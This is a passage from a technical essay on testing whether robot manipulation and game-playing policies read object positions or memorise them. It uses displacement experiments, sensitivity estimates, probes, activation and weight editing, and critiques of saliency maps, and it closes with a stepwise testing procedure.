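Zhang and colleagues compared six VLAs and separated these failures by recording where the gripper first closed. In one test, they moved three objects in LIBERO's Goal suite and left the old places empty. When an object had moved less than 20 cm, π0.5 first closed on it in all 40 episodes but completed the task in only 47.5% of them. We might have wrongly blamed memory for the failures if we had seen only the success rate. When the object had moved more than 30 cm, π0.5 first closed on it in 24% of episodes.

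A steady success rate can also hide changes in which cases succeed. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) reports that the success rate of one policy, HiMem-WAM, barely moved when the camera view changed partway through a task, even though 66 cases went from success to failure and 67 from failure to success. Some of these reversals may be due to chance, and running the task twice without the camera change would show how many to expect.

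### The direction of the error

When a robot arm misses an object that has been moved, where it reaches is much more informative than the fact that it missed. If its errors were spread evenly over a table 60 cm square, only about one in 290 would land within 2 cm of the object's old position. A few reaches to that spot are therefore hard to explain as random error. They show that memory determined the movement, although the network may still have detected the object's new position.

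We can measure the effect as a sensitivity. Suppose a bottle stands 30 cm from the robot's base and the gripper closes at 30 cm. We move the bottle to 40 cm and change nothing else, and the gripper closes at 31 cm:

sensitivity = (31 − 30) / (40 − 30) = 0.1

A policy that fully read the position would have a sensitivity of 1, so this one has mostly memorised it.

An average of 0.1 can result from two different behaviours. The arm may move 1 cm towards the new position every time, or it may go all the way there in one trial out of ten and to the old position in the rest. The maze agent was closer to the second pattern. Plotting the individual reaches as well as averaging them shows which pattern the arm follows.

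The change should also make competing explanations predict different places, as the permeable wall did in CoinRun. When Zhang and colleagues swapped the target with another object, the arm could have returned to the old place because of the scene or because of the instruction, since training had paired both with that place. They then kept the scene the same and requested a different object. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the scene's usual target place in all 100 episodes each, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200, so these policies had tied a position to the scene. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 mostly went to where the requested object had stood in its own training task, in 197, 191 and 157 of 200 episodes, which showed that they had tied a position to the object's name.

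*Labference* (2026), a benchmark for laboratory robots, uses a rotation to distinguish reading from remembering. The robot puts a tube in a rack and has to retrieve it after the rack has turned 180 degrees. Reaching for the tube's old position in the room is a different error from misremembering which slot it was in.

### How many trials it takes

The two trials in each pair should start from the same state except for the object's position, which is the old one in one trial and the new one in the other. Any constant bias, such as a gripper that always closes 1 cm short, then cancels out when the trials are compared.

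Suppose each reach varies randomly with a standard deviation of σ, independently in the two trials, and the object moves a distance d. One pair then gives the sensitivity with a standard deviation of √2·σ/d. With a scatter of 2 cm and a move of 10 cm, this is 0.28. To tell 0.1 from 0.9, we can average over n pairs and check whether the result is above or below 0.5. The number of pairs needed is

n ≥ 2 · (zσ / hd)²

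where h is half the gap between the two sensitivities, here 0.4, and z is 2.33 for a 1% chance of error. This gives 2.7, so three pairs are enough.

| Scatter of each reach | Distance moved | Sensitivities to tell apart | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cm | 10 cm | 0.1 and 0.9 | 3 |
| 5 cm | 10 cm | 0.1 and 0.9 | 17 |
| 2 cm | 2 cm | 0.1 and 0.9 | 68 |
| 2 cm | 10 cm | 0.1 and 0.3 | 44 |

Moving the object farther greatly reduces the number of trials needed, but it may take the object outside the range where the arm learned to grasp.

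The formula assumes the reaches cluster around one place. If the policy goes all the way to the object in 10% of trials, it takes 29 pairs to have a 95% chance of seeing it do so at least once. The pairs should also come from different scenes, because if a policy is deterministic, repeating the same scene ten times provides no more information than running it once.

### Auditing the data and removing inputs

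An audit of the training data doesn't require running the policy. For object positions, the placement radius is a quick way to check how much they vary. The audit should also cover combinations of variables, because a variable can change across the dataset but stay constant within each scene. In LIBERO's Object suite, for example, the target differs between scenes but is always the same within each one.

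An audit of the training data can show that a policy had the opportunity to memorise, but not whether it did. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 all trained on the same LIBERO demonstrations, so an audit of those demonstrations would give the same warning for all three. Zhang and colleagues measured how much attention each network directed from an object's name to that object in the image after the object had moved. This was 6.4 times the image average in π0.5 and close to the average in the other two. The difference existed before the LIBERO training, so it came from earlier stages of training.

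Removing an input shows whether the policy depends on it, but the black-image tests showed that this reveals little about how the policy uses the input. The same problem arises with language, where a policy may need a familiar-looking instruction and still ignore which object the instruction names.

### Encoded but not in control

Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested two VLAs, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which also learn to predict what the cameras will show next. They used the ten scenes of LIBERO's Object suite, each containing six objects. They changed only the name of the requested object, so that "pick up the ketchup" became "pick up the milk". The milk was visible and within reach.

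A separate test replaced the nouns in the instruction with random nouns, or the whole instruction with a random sentence, and measured how often the policy still completed the original task.

| Model | Went for the original object (%) | Went for the requested object (%) | Original task solved, normal instruction (%) | Solved, random nouns (%) | Solved, random sentence (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
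| π0.5 | 86.5 | 13.0 | 98.2 | 96.6 | 64.9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 96.5 | 1.3 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 52.8 |
| FastWAM | 98.3 | 0.5 | 100.0 | 92.6 | 87.0 |
| LingBot-VA | 96.3 | 1.8 | 99.6 | 83.4 | 49.2 |

The random sentences hurt performance considerably, so the policies were not simply ignoring language. But when the instruction named another object on the table, they nearly always went for the original one. Two of the models were also tested on a real robot, where π0.5 went for the original object in 80.8% of trials and GR00T in 94.2%.

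Jiang and colleagues then trained linear probes on the two VLAs' activations, averaged over the words of the instruction. The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly, before and after the models trained on the robot tasks. The networks therefore encoded the right object even when the arm reached for the wrong one. The researchers note that a successful probe doesn't show that the policy uses the information.

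The probe result is also less surprising than it sounds. The instruction contains the object's name, so a probe could succeed if the network merely preserved the word "milk" without locating the milk in the image. The two-weight policy with w = 0 and b = 0.5 is an extreme example, since a probe on its input recovers the goal's position perfectly even though the position has no effect on the output.

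Training on the robot tasks changed how the networks organised information about the scene and the requested object. Jiang and colleagues split the activations into 12 components and measured how much of each one's variation depended on the scene and how much on the object. In π0.5, from the second layer onwards, all 12 depended more on the scene and less on the object after training. This shift fits the arm's behaviour, but the researchers do not claim that it caused the behaviour.

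Their result for π0.5 also differs from that of Zhang and colleagues, who found that the model usually followed the object's name to a stored position. The two explanations sometimes predict the same place, because the suite's targets share only two positions. That overlap probably doesn't account for the whole difference, which remains unexplained. The two studies would be easier to compare if both had recorded the gripper's coordinates.

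### Editing activations

Editing activations can show whether the information affects the action. The experiments on the maze agent and on unusual counts did this by replacing activations from one run of the network with those from another, which is called activation patching. As *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out, this takes a lot of compute in large networks, because each combination of layer and position requires another run. With 20 layers and 500 positions, that would be 10,000 runs.

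Researchers can miss an effect by replacing activations at the wrong positions. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports tests of nine vision-language models on pictures such as a blue banana. Replacing activations only at the text positions changed at most 2% of answers. Replacing them only at the image positions reproduced between 70% (in Qwen2-VL) and about 100% (in several others) of the effect of replacing them everywhere. This is further reason to doubt the experiment on unusual counts, which replaced activations at only one text position.

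Zhang and colleagues edited two policies that behaved similarly and found a difference between them. When they stopped π0.5 from using the instruction directly to choose movements, it completed 81 of 200 tasks with swapped objects, up from 15. The same edit did not help π0, which first closed its gripper at the old place in 198 episodes, compared with 197 before. π0.5 had usable information about the new position, but another part of the network was overriding it. The edits revealed no sign of such information in π0.

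Strengthening the route through the image as well as suppressing the direct one, without further training, raised π0.5's success rate from 16.6% to 40.8% in the Object suite with swapped positions. This partly answers the objection that an arm fails at new positions because it never learned to grasp there. In many of these episodes, the policy already had the skill but went to the wrong place. The edit did not help with the barbecue sauce, where the network's attention hardly favoured the right object even before the edit.

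### Changing a Craftax agent through its weights

*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a case where probing and editing activations failed but changing the weights succeeded. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for a billion steps in Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft. It earned rewards for achievements such as gathering materials, making tools and fighting monsters.

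The researcher first trained probes on the agent's activations to predict what it would do next, such as which item it would gather or craft. The probes were accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation. If the agent has wood and is standing beside a crafting table, its next move is often obvious from the observation alone. Without this comparison, the accurate probes could have been mistaken for evidence of an internal goal. Adding the probes' directions to the agent's activations also failed to make it pursue other goals.

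The researcher then trained copies of the agent for another 50 million steps, each rewarded for only one thing, such as killing cows or placing stone on water. A penalty kept the changes to the weights small. Copying only the 500 to 50,000 most changed weights, out of 5 million, back into the original agent was enough to make it perform as well as the retrained copy on the new task.

Training the copies again with different random seeds changed many of the same weights, so their location was not arbitrary. Copying the weights for two tasks together usually made the agent pursue both. But the experiment doesn't show that the original agent had stored its goals in those weights. The researcher thinks the training probably strengthened existing reflexes, such as attacking a nearby cow, and found no evidence of a general mechanism that could direct the agent toward any target.

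Probes also miss memorised constants. Like Turner's comparison of two maze runs, a probe can pick up only what varies, and a goal stored in the bias b has the same effect in every run. But changing b immediately changes the destination.

### What saliency maps miss

Saliency maps, like those that highlighted the scoreboard in Sonic, were an early way to study what a game-playing agent had learned. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour that other researchers had based on such maps, and found that only three came with more direct experimental evidence.

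Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks in Breakout sideways, along with the tunnel through them, and found that the highlighting in saliency maps did not consistently follow the tunnel. That highlighting had been the basis for a popular claim that agents learn to aim the ball through the tunnel. In another game, Amidar, the researchers found no meaningful relationship between an enemy's distance from the agent and how strongly the maps highlighted it, even when they moved the enemies. The maps had seemed to show the agent paying more attention to nearby enemies.

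The map may have been accurate despite the Breakout result. An agent that had memorised what to do about a tunnel in one place might really use those pixels differently when the tunnel moved. The map can't distinguish that memorised response from a general ability to aim at tunnels, but moving the tunnel and watching where the agent sends the ball could.

Researchers have continued to rely on saliency maps. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists 32 works on them and only five on counterfactual states, altered situations that help explain an agent's choice. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tries to make the analysis more systematic and identifies only two earlier studies that moved in that direction.

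Saliency maps are hard to check because there is no known right answer to compare them with. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) addresses this by rebuilding the Atari 2600 as a program that supports gradient-based saliency methods and exactly matches a reference emulator on 64 games. Researchers can use it to test those methods on a machine whose workings they know completely, but this doesn't reveal why a trained agent chose a move.

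### Why varied training makes networks easier to inspect

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined the CoinRun model that jbkjr and Langosco later tested with displaced coins. They found features in its third layer that responded to recognisable objects, including coins, enemies and buzzsaws. To check the buzzsaw feature, they edited the weights to make the agent blind to that feature. The share of levels it failed because of buzzsaws rose from 0.37% to 12.76%, while other failures hardly changed. Making the buzzsaws invisible to the original agent raised the share to 32.20%, so the edited agent could still detect some of them in another way.

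When the team trained an agent on only 100 levels, most recognisable features disappeared. The agent's estimate of future reward rose smoothly through each level, which suggests that it had memorised how long the level lasted. The features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. The team then varied the number of training levels, and two researchers rated how many features they could interpret. The table gives averages over two models and, for the ratings, both researchers.

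| Training levels | New levels completed (%) | Features rated interpretable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.0 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 74.2 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 97.5 | 68 |
| 100,000 | 99.3 | 84 |

Hilton and colleagues proposed that interpretable features tend to arise only when training is varied enough at the level of detail in question, a hypothesis they call highly unproven. Two researchers rated the features subjectively, and for one model trained on 100 levels, one rated 52.5% of features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

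If the hypothesis is right, inspecting a network's features works worst on the policies most likely to have memorised their surroundings. Finding readable features doesn't rule out memorisation, since this CoinRun model had a feature for coins and still ran past them.

### An order for the tests

A team that only needs to know whether it can safely move an object can stop after step 5. The later steps help explain or fix a failure.

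1. List the facts that the task depends on, and calculate how much each varies in the training data, both overall and within each scene or instruction. For reinforcement learning, use the states that the agent visits late in training, when its routine has settled.
2. Check whether the policy can observe each fact, either directly or from its recent history. If it can't, add a sensor or make sure the fact stays the same.
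3. Blank out or scramble one input at a time. If the behaviour stays the same in varied scenes, the policy probably isn't using that input. If the behaviour gets worse, the policy may still be using the input only to recognise the scene.
4. Move one object, within the training range if there is one, and record where the policy goes. Three pairs of trials can expose a strong habit, but about 30 pairs in different scenes are better for finding occasional exceptions.
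5. If two explanations predict the same destination, make a change that separates them, such as requesting a different object in the same scene.
6. Probe the activations for the object's position, and compare the result with a probe on the raw input. Then edit the activations to see whether the information affects the action.
7. Fine-tune a copy of the policy on data in which the fact varies, and repeat step 4 with positions left out of that data. If the sensitivity is now close to 1, the policy has learned to read the position. If it reaches only the new training positions, it has memorised a longer list.
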